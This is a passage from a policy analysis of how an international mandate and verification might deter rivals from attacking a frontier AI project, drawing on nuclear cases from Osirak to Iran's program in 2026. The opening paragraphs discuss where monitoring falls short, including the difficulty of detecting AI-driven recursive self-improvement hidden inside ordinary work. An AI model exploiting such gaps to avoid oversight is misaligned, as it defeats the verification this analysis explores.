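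Records of chip ownership help but are incomplete. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Their analysis uses public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

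Algorithmic progress makes the search harder. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 6,000 in four years and could fit in a site that satellites tend to miss. A treaty would have to lower its limits to keep up. The draft by Scher and colleagues would already require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and a cluster that size is far too small for anyone to find reliably from outside.

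The use of finished models is perhaps the largest gap in inspection. Most of the tests above check for training, while a rival might be more afraid of what the sponsor does with a model it has already trained. A probe on the power supply can't show whether a model is helping customers or planning a cyberattack. It would also struggle to reveal an intelligence recursion, because much of an AI system's research consists of writing code and text, which is ordinary permitted work for a model. Whistleblowers might notice, but Baker and colleagues warn that their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

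### The case for thin transparency

Given these difficulties, governments may prefer thin transparency, meaning declarations, notifications and hotlines without inspectors. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes the new US-China dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and prevent accidental escalation. They include no verification or enforcement and would not change the balance of AI power.

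Their great advantage is that they expose very little, so s stays at 0.5. They can also help in an emergency. Suppose the project has a mandate and P is 0.25 when some of the sponsor's AI agents accidentally break into the rival's government networks. The rival suspects an attack, so P rises to 0.40 and the rival now prefers to strike (20 > 17). A quick call with technical details that the rival can check might bring P back down before anyone acts.

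But a sponsor can easily send false reassurances, so thin transparency is weak against one that hides recursive self-improvement. Declarations are more useful when the rival can check them with its own satellites and spies, because a false count of large data centers would then be evidence of bad faith. The warship treaties between the world wars suggest that a limit on very large, visible sites might be possible without inspectors, but a ban on autonomous research would almost certainly require them.

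Hendrycks and Khoja think that finer restrictions require transparency and verification backed by the threat of sabotage. They also expect states to be slow to adopt verification without a strong reason, which they think the threat of sabotage provides. The threat could just as easily make a sponsor hide its sites, since in Coe and Vaynman's model a state refuses inspection when it fears that the inspecting state will use the results to attack.

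The Los Angeles Times reported that the Trump administration was divided over whether to negotiate with China at all when the senior US officials expressed their doubts about verification. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more positive about the dialogue's limited aim, which he described as moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The officials' doubts are reasonable given the technology of 2026, but further research could change that. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the US government to set up a verification project at a national laboratory, with Nvidia's help and perhaps in collaboration with other countries.

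Liu Chong, of a think tank linked to China's state-security ministry, has argued that cooperation on AI need not involve sharing model parameters, which include the weights. This is compatible with chip counts, hashes and compliance verdicts, which can be shared without transferring the weights. It doesn't settle whether China would let foreign inspectors or their instruments into its data centers.

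## What happened to lawful nuclear programs in Iraq and South Asia

Since the 1940s, governments have repeatedly had to decide whether to tolerate or attack a rival's nuclear program, and some of those programs were clearly lawful. Their history is the closest available evidence on whether a mandate could reduce rivals' incentive to threaten an AI project. Like AI, nuclear technology has civilian and military uses, since a reactor that makes electricity can also make plutonium for bombs. The law also separates permitted programs from forbidden ones. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them but keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. They also accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material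 stays in civilian use.

The nuclear analogy is imperfect. The NPT permits civilian programs in general, whereas a mandate would approve one named project. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they have no comparable measure of what an AI system can do. Israel's two surprise strikes on reactors each hit a single site in a weaker state, while the sponsor of a frontier AI project is likely to be a great power with many data centers. An intelligence recursion might also speed itself up, which no nuclear program could do.

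### What predicts an attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) sought to explain attacks on states that did not yet have nuclear weapons. They collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another state's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes many of these cases. The attacks include Allied raids on a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway and the American bombing of Iraqi sites in 1991. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it strike a South African plant, but Washington did not take up the idea and the attack never happened.

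States were more likely to attack a nuclear program, or seriously plan to, when they had already fought the state that ran it, when that state was highly autocratic, and when the two governments' foreign policies diverged. Every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India also considered or built the bomb. The statistical model's coefficient for past violence is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95 percent range of about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is very probably real but its size is uncertain. Another team later reran the original code on the original data and got the same figures, which confirms the calculation but adds no new cases.

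Fuhrmann and Kreps also found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. If they are right, a mandate might add very little to C.

Individual decisions give a different impression. In the 1980s, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved plans to bomb Kahuta, Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant, but India abandoned the raid at the last minute. Fuhrmann reports that Indian officials feared, among other things, that "the international community would condemn us". The way the study defines its cases may explain part of this discrepancy. India's plan counts as serious consideration of an attack, so it stays in the data even if fear of condemnation stopped the raid.

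The predictors that Fuhrmann reports don't include treaty membership or safeguards. The result on condemnation is the closest to a measure of legal status, but it doesn't show whether legal approval protects a program, because a government may expect condemnation for bombing any country in peacetime. India, for example, worried about the reaction to an attack on Kahuta, which had no international approval and no safeguards.

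### Why approved projects might look safer than others

Mandates might have no effect even if researchers found that rivals seldom attacked authorized AI projects and often attacked unauthorized ones. For example, rivals might consider 60 of 100 projects tolerable and 40 threatening. They might ignore mandates completely and attack 5 percent of the tolerable projects and half of the threatening ones, while the authorizing body approves 90 percent of the tolerable projects and 10 percent of the threatening ones.

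| Projects | Number | Expected attacks | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a mandate | 58 | 4.7 | 8% |
| Without a mandate | 42 | 18.3 | 44% |

Projects without a mandate suffer attacks more than five times as often, purely because the body approved projects that rivals would have tolerated anyway.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, raised this problem about treaties in general. Other scholars had found that states usually comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school board member who finds that school orchestras play no more wrong notes in concerts after losing most of their rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments prefer treaties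 that require only small changes from what they would have done anyway.

More demanding treaties need stronger enforcement. In an example by Downs and colleagues, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if each state would answer cheating with two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. By analogy, a sponsor that obeyed an undemanding mandate would give a rival little evidence that it would also obey a ban on recursion.

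von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested the problem on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions. Her data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26 percent of the yearly observations and nonsignatories in 76 percent. But much of the change came before signature. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years beforehand, partly because the Fund urged governments to sign once they had removed their restrictions.

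Von Stein adjusted for differences that researchers can't observe, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, and concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own. The political scientist Beth Simmons, whose earlier research had found a substantial effect, disagreed. She and Daniel Hopkins compared signatories with similar nonsignatories and still found that the promise had an effect.

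The NPT's effect is also hard to measure. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a country may have joined because it never planned to build a bomb, or may have given up its plans because it joined. Governments also hide weapons programs, so researchers can't be sure which countries had one.

Selection could also make mandates look worse than they are. If sponsors sought approval mainly when they expected an attack, authorized projects might be attacked more often than others even though every mandate reduced its project's risk of attack.

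Case studies do not solve this problem, but they can show what a rival knew about a program and how much an attack cost. The cases below differ in whether the program was lawful and how much of it outsiders could see.

| Case | Legal position | What outsiders could check | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Lawful civilian reactor | IAEA inspected declared material | Israel bombed it |
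| Syria's al-Kibar reactor, 2007 | Syria never declared it | No inspections, only foreign intelligence | Israel bombed it |
| India's program after 2008 | Exporting states approved civilian trade | IAEA inspected only civilian sites | Pakistan expanded its own program and blocked treaty talks |
| Indian and Pakistani nuclear sites since 1991 | Each country promised not to attack the other's sites | Lists of locations, no inspections under the agreement | No confirmed attack |

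### Iraq's safeguarded reactor

France supplied the Osirak reactor, at a research center near Baghdad, for peaceful purposes. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1970 and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities. Iranian aircraft slightly damaged the reactor in September 1980, at the start of the Iran-Iraq War. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

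Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein "would have produced his three, four, five bombs". Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Fuhrmann notes that its hostile statements had made matters worse. Israel also wanted to strike before the reactor started operating, because bombing it afterward could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Begin faced an election on 30 June and feared that his opponents would not order the raid if they won.

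Safeguards could not relieve Begin's main fear, because inspectors could report where Iraq's declared uranium was on the day they visited but could not know what Saddam would do with the reactor in five years. The NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice, so even perfect compliance in 1981 would not have solved Fearon's commitment problem.

People also disagreed about how much the inspections would reveal. Roger Richter, an IAEA inspector who resigned after the raid, told the US Senate that Iraq could have made plutonium in secret between visits. The agency's director general, Sigvard Eklund, defended the safeguards and called the raid an attack on them. Later critics of the raid argued that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium and that France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if it had discovered cheating.

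In the running example, a rival could trust inspectors and still attack. Under thorough inspection, with s = 0.9 and P = 0.10, attacking an authorized project averts 9 units of harm, but the rival loses 17 units by attacking. If the rival thinks its survival is at stake, L rises from 100 to 200, so the attack averts 18 units and becomes worthwhile.

The law on attacking nuclear sites was still new. *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities* (2025), from the Vienna research center VCDNP, traces the first prohibitions to two 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions. The first protocol protects nuclear power stations, but Osirak was a research reactor and Israel had not joined the protocol. Iraq had a stronger legal argument under the United Nations Charter, which forbids using force against another state's territory except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval.

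The Security Council accepted that argument on 19 June. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted for Resolution 487, according to the Council's voting record. *Resolution 487 (1981)* condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter, noted the IAEA's testimony that Iraq had applied safeguards satisfactorily, and affirmed Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program. It also said that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to put its nuclear facilities under safeguards.

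The resolution imposed no sanctions. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, had negotiated the text with Iraq's foreign minister to keep sanctions out. The United States delayed deliveries of F-16 fighters to Israel but resumed them that summer, and the IAEA suspended technical assistance to Israel. Israel did not pay Iraq for the damage or open its main nuclear facility to inspectors, and Prime Minister Begin won re-election.

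Osirak is therefore strong evidence that legal status, even with inspections, can fail to stop a determined attacker. Iraq also repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished civilian power plant at Bushehr during the Iran-Iraq War, and in 2025 Israel and the United States attacked an Iranian program that safeguards had made highly transparent, according to the research institute SIPRI. But Osirak doesn't show that legal status had no effect, because Israel might have bombed the reactor sooner if it had been illegal. Before the bombing, Israel asked France to stop the project, and in 1979 saboteurs, widely believed to be Israeli agents, damaged reactor parts in a French warehouse.

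Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that had not previously existed. The raid also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult technical method. The new program was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money. Inspectors kept visiting Iraq's declared facilities during the 1980s but did not discover the secret work until after the 1991 war.

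On this evidence, the legal description of the program in 1981 was more accurate than Begin's. The evidence also suggests that Israel overestimated what the attack would achieve, although Saddam could have started a weapons program later even without the raid. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from International Security, warns that a strike can drive a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. An attack on an authorized AI project might similarly lead the sponsor to expel inspectors and continue at a hidden site. A rival that expected this would have a reason for restraint even if nobody respected the mandate.

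### Syria's undeclared reactor

In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Syria belonged to the NPT but had not told the IAEA about the site. After the raid, Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Fuhrmann writes that few leaders condemned Israel, which led some observers to conclude that other governments secretly welcomed the attack. The Security Council passed no resolution.

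Israel attacked both reactors, so the difference in their legal status didn't change its decision. That difference may have affected the reaction, since the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack on the lawful reactor. As in the running example, a higher C doesn't necessarily prevent an attack.

The contrast has other possible explanations. Israel did not publicly admit the Syrian raid until 2018, and Syria did not want to draw attention to a reactor it denied having, so other governments had little reason to debate the raid. Syria was also more isolated than Iraq had been in 1981. France had built Iraq's reactor, and many states were trading with Baghdad. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor, so most governments in 2007 could not have been sure that Syria had broken its obligations.

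Before Israel attacked, its prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. Bush thought the mission would be easy for the air force but refused, and later wrote that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification "would create severe blowback". He was worried about how other countries would see a surprise attack, not about whether Syria had a right to the reactor, and he apparently expected a far stronger reaction than Israel received.

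Governments have done little to make the rules clearer. *How can we protect nuclear facilities?*, published on the political science blog The Loop, argues that states have increasingly presented force as a way to uphold nonproliferation, and that this has weakened the IAEA's safeguards. It also says that the most influential states have resisted a complete ban on attacks against civilian nuclear installations. An AI mandate that relied on a general rule against attacking data centers could face the same resistance from states that wanted to keep the option of attacking them.

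### India's waiver and Pakistan's response

The closest nuclear precedent for a mandate is probably the waiver that the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India in September 2008. The group, which then had 45 members, coordinates rules for nuclear exports. India had never joined the NPT and had used a research reactor supplied by Canada to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. The group's rules barred members from selling reactors or fuel to a country in India's position unless it put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. The waiver exempted India by name.

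India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, put 14 of its 22 existing or planned power reactors under safeguards, and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. The safeguards did not cover the other eight reactors or the weapons program, which worried Pakistan more than the inspected sites did. Pakistan, which was not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had no vote, objected that India could run its civilian reactors on imported fuel and save its own uranium for bombs.

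Pakistan did not threaten to bomb the newly approved program. It warned the IAEA's members in July 2008 that the arrangement could lead to an arms race, and it asked for a similar arrangement from the United States, which refused. China then agreed to build Pakistan two more power reactors, claiming that an older contract exempted the reactors from the group's rules. Pakistan also blocked talks in Geneva on a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in bombs.

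The waiver fairly clearly affected the fissile material talks by giving Pakistan another argument for a position it already held. Pakistan had long complained that a ban on new production would preserve India's larger existing stock of material. In May 2009 it joined a consensus on a program of work that included the talks, but then it stopped them from starting, and its diplomats cited India's special treatment.

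The effect on Pakistan's own production is harder to establish. Pakistan makes plutonium for weapons in reactors at Khushab.

| Approximate date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The first Khushab reactor begins operating |
| 2002 | Pakistan is building a second reactor |
| July 2005 | India and the United States announce their nuclear deal |
| 2006 | Work begins on a third reactor |
| September 2008 | India receives the waiver |
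| 2011 | Work begins on a fourth reactor |

The waiver can't explain the second reactor. The third also came before the final vote, although Pakistan already knew about the deal by then. Pakistan had other reasons to want more plutonium. India's conventional forces were larger, and after a military standoff in 2001 and 2002 its army had begun planning for rapid attacks across the border. Pakistan responded with a short-range nuclear missile, which it first tested in 2011. The waiver probably strengthened a policy that Pakistan would have followed in some form without it.

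Outside estimates put India's and Pakistan's arsenals at about 60 to 70 warheads each in 2009 and 170 to 180 each in 2025. India has not used the waiver to pull far ahead in the way Pakistan feared, though these numbers don't show how much unused fissile material each country holds.

The waiver gave India legal approval and also let it buy fuel and reactors abroad, so Pakistan's reaction doesn't show the effect of legal approval alone. Pakistan responded by competing, an option missing from the running example, where the rival can only attack, threaten or leave the project alone. An AI rival that lost a vote might likewise put more money into its own project and refuse to discuss limits on AI development. This would be more likely if the mandate also gave the sponsor better access to chips or foreign investment, since L would then rise.

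### The agreement not to attack nuclear installations

India and Pakistan had already made a separate agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Both had considered such strikes during the 1980s. Fuhrmann describes India's plans to attack Kahuta and says Pakistani officials considered raids on Indian installations during a crisis in 1984. The two countries' leaders reached an informal understanding against such attacks in December 1985, and their governments signed a formal agreement on 31 December 1988, which took effect in 1991.

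India and Pakistan have each agreed not to damage the other's nuclear installations, and not to encourage or join anyone else in doing so. Every 1 January, they exchange lists of the sites and their locations. The agreement doesn't provide for inspections, and each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list, in 1992. The agreement also doesn't limit what either country does at the listed sites, and both continued to develop nuclear weapons.

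The agreement has survived two serious rounds of fighting. In 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops and militants crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-controlled Kashmir, and India fought for more than two months to drive them out. Neither side attacked a nuclear installation. But the war was a weak test of the agreement, because India kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and so was not close to bombing anything deep inside Pakistan.

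The fighting of May 2025 was a better test of the agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. After gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, India fired missiles into Pakistan, and the two countries exchanged air, missile and drone attacks for four days. On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons and one at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills, where some analysts believe Pakistan stores nuclear weapons. An Indian air marshal denied rumors that India had hit the hills too, and said he had not known that they contained a nuclear installation. The IAEA said that no radiation had leaked from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. The two governments exchanged their lists of nuclear facilities as usual the following January.

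Fear of retaliation may be enough to explain this restraint, even if the agreement had no effect. Radioactive material from a damaged reactor could drift across the border, and an attack on a weapons store could look like an attempt to disarm the other country before a larger war. Each side could respond with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that retaliation does not deter attackers concerns targets without nuclear weapons, so it doesn't rule out this explanation. The order of events also favors it, because the two countries' leaders had decided against attacks three years before their governments signed the agreement. Von Stein's signatories also changed their behavior before making a legal commitment.

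The lists could still have helped, because a country that wants to avoid nuclear sites has to know where they are. An air force planning dozens of strikes in a few days could otherwise hit one by mistake. With a shared list, both governments also have the same understanding of which buildings are off limits, much like the focal points that coordinate third states. The rumors about the Kirana Hills show how difficult this is when one side has not openly acknowledged a site's purpose.

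Researchers would need a case in which India or Pakistan could have destroyed a listed nuclear site without risking retaliation, and chose not to, to separate the effect of their non-attack agreement from fear of retaliation. There has been no clear case in South Asia since the nuclear tests of 1998. Even if the agreement did prevent an attack, it protects both countries' sites, so each has something to lose by breaking it. A mandate for a single AI project would not give the rival similar protection unless it also covered the rival's data centers.

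## Iran's nuclear program under agreement and under attack

Iran allows a closer test of the effect of law than comparisons between Iraq, Syria and South Asia, because those places also differ in many other ways. Iran's main nuclear sites and its chief rivals, Israel and the United States, have stayed largely the same for two decades. Over that time the UN Security Council forbade Iran to enrich uranium, accepted enrichment within limits and then, in the view of most Western governments, forbade it again. Inspectors also gained and lost access.

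Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to a few percent for power reactors or about 90 percent for bombs. Most of the work comes early. By the standard formula, assuming 0.3 percent is left in the waste, uranium enriched to 3.67 percent has already had 64 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, uranium at 20 percent has had 90 percent, and uranium at 60 percent has had 98 percent. Governments therefore watch the breakout time, an estimate of how long a country would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, not counting the additional time needed to build it.

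### Sabotage before the deal

Iranian exiles revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, traces the legal steps that followed. The IAEA's board found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to declare nuclear material and activities. In 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and then imposed sanctions. Iran continued, and reached 20 percent enrichment in 2010.

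Saboteurs attacked Iran's nuclear program while inspectors were still visiting its declared plants. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. It changed the centrifuges' speed while showing operators normal readings. Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists. Israel also threatened air strikes. In September 2012, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu showed the UN General Assembly a drawing of a bomb, on which he marked the limit he would tolerate on Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent. Iran then converted part of that stock into another form and stayed below the limit, so the threat may have worked.

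When Iran reached an interim agreement with six powers in November 2013, American officials put its breakout time at two to three months.

### What the Security Council endorsed in 2015

Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) reached the full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015. The Security Council endorsed it unanimously in Resolution 2231, which gave Iran's nuclear program something close to an international mandate, subject to inspection.

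| Subject | Limit or duty | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Enriched uranium | 300 kg in gas form | 15 years |
| Enrichment at Natanz | 5,060 centrifuges of an old design | 10 years |
| Enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | None | 15 years |
| Making of key centrifuge parts | IAEA monitoring | 20 years |
| Uranium from mines and mills | IAEA monitoring | 25 years |

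The permitted stock contained about 7 kg of uranium-235, less than the 25 kg the IAEA considers roughly enough for a weapon. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information than ordinary safeguards. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, the deal allowed 24 days to settle the dispute. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of verifying these commitments at €10.4 million a year.

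These terms lengthened the breakout time to about a year, which made it safer for a rival to wait. Suppose inspectors would need two weeks to notice that Iran was racing to build a bomb, and the rival's air force would need four more to prepare a strike. With a breakout time of 52 weeks, the rival would still have 46 weeks to act. With a breakout time of 13 weeks, the rival would have seven, and with one week, Iran would finish before inspectors noticed.

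The deal could also end through an unusual procedure known as snapback. If any of the six powers complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China couldn't protect Iran with their own vetoes, as they could against new sanctions.

Israel had no vote on the resolution, and Netanyahu said the deal did not bind it. In January 2018, Israeli agents stole a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse. But no one is known to have sabotaged an Iranian nuclear site or killed an Iranian nuclear scientist between the interim agreement and the American withdrawal.

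### The American withdrawal and new sabotage

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran stayed within them for another year. In July 2019 it enriched uranium past the deal's limit of 3.67 percent and then stopped at about 4.5 percent, while its stock grew to several times the permitted size. By mid-2020 the breakout time had fallen to perhaps three or four months.

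On 2 July 2020, an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. That November, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons research. Iran blamed Israel for both. Inspectors still had full access under the 2015 deal when both attacks happened, and Iran imposed most of its restrictions on that access afterward.

| Attack | What Iran did next |
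|---|---|
| Killing of Fakhrizadeh, November 2020 | Passed a law that led to 20 percent enrichment in January 2021 and an end to the Additional Protocol in February |
| Blackout at Natanz, April 2021 | Began enriching to 60 percent within days |
| Drone attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, June 2021 | Kept inspectors from replacing the cameras there for months |
| Israeli and American air strikes, June 2025 | Passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |

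In Iran, attacks usually came before restrictions on inspectors, so the fact that sabotage and poor inspection occurred together doesn't show that rivals attack when they can't see inside a program. Iran sometimes restricted access for other reasons. In June 2022, for example, it removed 27 cameras after the IAEA's board criticized it.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, by a vote of 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions (Murphy, 2025, *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*). The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), mainly concerns Iran's failure to explain nuclear material left at undeclared sites by a program that ended in the early 2000s. The board also expressed concern about Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium and supported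 the talks then under way between Iran and the United States.

Israel attacked the next morning, bombing nuclear sites and killing senior commanders and, by its own account, more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June, American bombers hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. American intelligence agencies had estimated the breakout time at about a week.

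The board's finding probably didn't cause the attack. Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and originally planned to strike in April. The finding may still have made the attack easier to justify politically, because Israel could cite a new international judgment against Iran. But it did not authorize force, and the board had not even referred the matter to the Security Council.

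Britain, France and Germany then used snapback to restore six earlier UN resolutions. According to the IAEA's board, these applied again from 28 September 2025 and again required Iran to stop all enrichment. Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution* (2026) reports a joint statement in which Iran, China and Russia said that the terms of Resolution 2231 had simply expired in October 2025. Governments therefore no longer agree on whether the Security Council forbids Iran to enrich.

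### The war of 2026

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, reported that inspectors had visited every undamaged nuclear facility at least once since the bombing, except a power plant in the early stages of construction. Iran still let no inspectors into the damaged facilities. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva on 26 February, and technical talks were due in Vienna the following week.

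On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump gave the nuclear program as one of his reasons. The attackers hit Natanz again in March and severely damaged a heavy water plant at Khondab, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

Iran does not seem to have been rebuilding. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that the agency had identified no repair or rebuilding work at any damaged facility since June 2025. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) quotes him and reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, has ruled out inspections of the bombed sites until the war is definitively over. The 440.9 kg of uranium remains unaccounted for. In Bas and Coe's model, an observer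 grows more suspicious when it gets no news, and the first round of bombing had left Iran's enemies with much less news.

The legal process moved slowly. According to four Western governments in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the board put off its report to the Security Council at several meetings to give Iran time to cooperate. It voted to refer Iran in September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding that should have led to a referral. By then, the two countries most worried about the program had attacked it twice.

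### What the attacks track

| Period | Threats and attacks | Enrichment and breakout time | Inspectors' access | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to November 2013 | Threats of air strikes, Stuxnet, four scientists killed | Up to 20%; two to three months by 2013 | Declared sites | UN ban on enrichment |
| November 2013 to May 2018 | Israeli warnings, theft of documents | Mostly 3.67 to 5%; about a year from 2016 | Very deep from 2016 | Interim deal, then Resolution 2231 |
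| May 2018 to June 2020 | American sanctions and threats, no known sabotage | Up to 4.5%; falling to three or four months | Very deep | Resolution 2231, United States outside the deal |
| July 2020 to 12 June 2025 | Sabotage, Fakhrizadeh killed, American threat to bomb | Up to 60%; about a week by the end | Shrinking from 2021 | Resolution 2231, Iran over its limits |
| 13 to 24 June 2025 | Israeli and American air strikes | 60%; about a week | None during the attacks | The same, plus the finding of noncompliance |
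| July 2025 to February 2026 | Threats, no further air strikes on nuclear sites | Unknown | Undamaged sites only | UN ban restored in September, disputed |
| Since 28 February 2026 | War, further air strikes | Unknown | Bushehr power plant only | The same; referral to the Security Council in September |

The legal status of Iran's nuclear program is a poor predictor of when it was attacked. In 2015 the United States voted for UN Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear agreement, and in June 2025 it bombed Iran while the resolution was still in force. The sabotage of 2020 and 2021 also took place under the resolution. Iran had exceeded the agreed limits by then, so the program under attack was no longer quite the one the Council had endorsed.

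In the year after the United States withdrew, Iran kept to the deal's limits, inspectors kept their access, and there was no known sabotage. Sabotage resumed in July 2020, when the resolution and the inspections were still in place but Iran had exceeded the limits. This comparison suggests that the limits on enrichment mattered more than the legal approval or the inspections, but it rests on very few events, and some sabotage may still be secret.

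Iran's nuclear capability doesn't fully explain the 2025 attack either. Its breakout time had been down to a week or two since about 2022, yet nobody bombed its enrichment plants for three years. By 2025, an attack was more likely to work and less likely to bring severe retaliation than in 2022. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, in 2024, and had destroyed much of Iran's air defense that October. Trump had also returned to office and threatened to bomb Iran if talks failed.

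### Did the deal buy restraint?

Supporters of the deal can point to more than six and a half years, from November 2013 to July 2020, without known sabotage of an Iranian nuclear site. Killings of Iranian nuclear scientists had been frequent before then. During those years Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium, and inspectors could have warned of an attempt to build a bomb long before it succeeded. Supporters can argue that approval and inspection together gave Israel less reason to attack and made an attack harder to justify.

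Skeptics reply that the pause in attacks began too early and ended at the wrong time for the agreement to explain it. The last killing of that period was in January 2012, and the last sabotage that Iran reported, an explosion that cut power lines to Fordow, was in August 2012. Both came more than a year before the interim agreement. Secret talks between American and Iranian officials had begun in Oman that summer, so diplomacy might explain the early pause, but a Security Council resolution adopted three years later can't. The pause then continued for two years after the United States withdrew from the agreement. On this view, Israel never accepted the deal and acted when Iran's capability grew and an opportunity arose.

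These readings differ less than they seem to, because the deal kept Iran's capability low. They differ on whether legal approval had any effect beyond that of the limits. It probably did, mainly through the United States. Fordow lies under about 80 meters of rock, and only the American air force had bombs large enough to give a single raid a good chance of reaching it. An American government that had just signed the deal was not going to carry out that raid, so Israel would have had to attack alone, with a lower chance of success.

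In the running example, suppose a rival's attack has a 50 percent chance of success with a powerful ally's help and a 20 percent chance without it. With help, the attack would avert an expected 17.5 units of harm, more than the 12 units the rival would lose by attacking. Without help, it would avert only 7, so the rival holds back. Similarly, a mandate for an AI project could help protect it by keeping the state most able to carry out an attack from helping the state most eager for one. A change of government in the more capable state could remove that protection, as it did when the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018.

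### Why the Bushehr reactor survived

The power reactor at Bushehr, on the Persian Gulf, had the strongest claim to legal protection of any Iranian site. Russia finished building it, supplies its low-enriched fuel and has agreed to take back the spent fuel, which makes it hard for Iran to extract plutonium. The IAEA inspects the reactor. When the Security Council imposed sanctions in 2006, it exempted equipment and fuel for reactors of this type.

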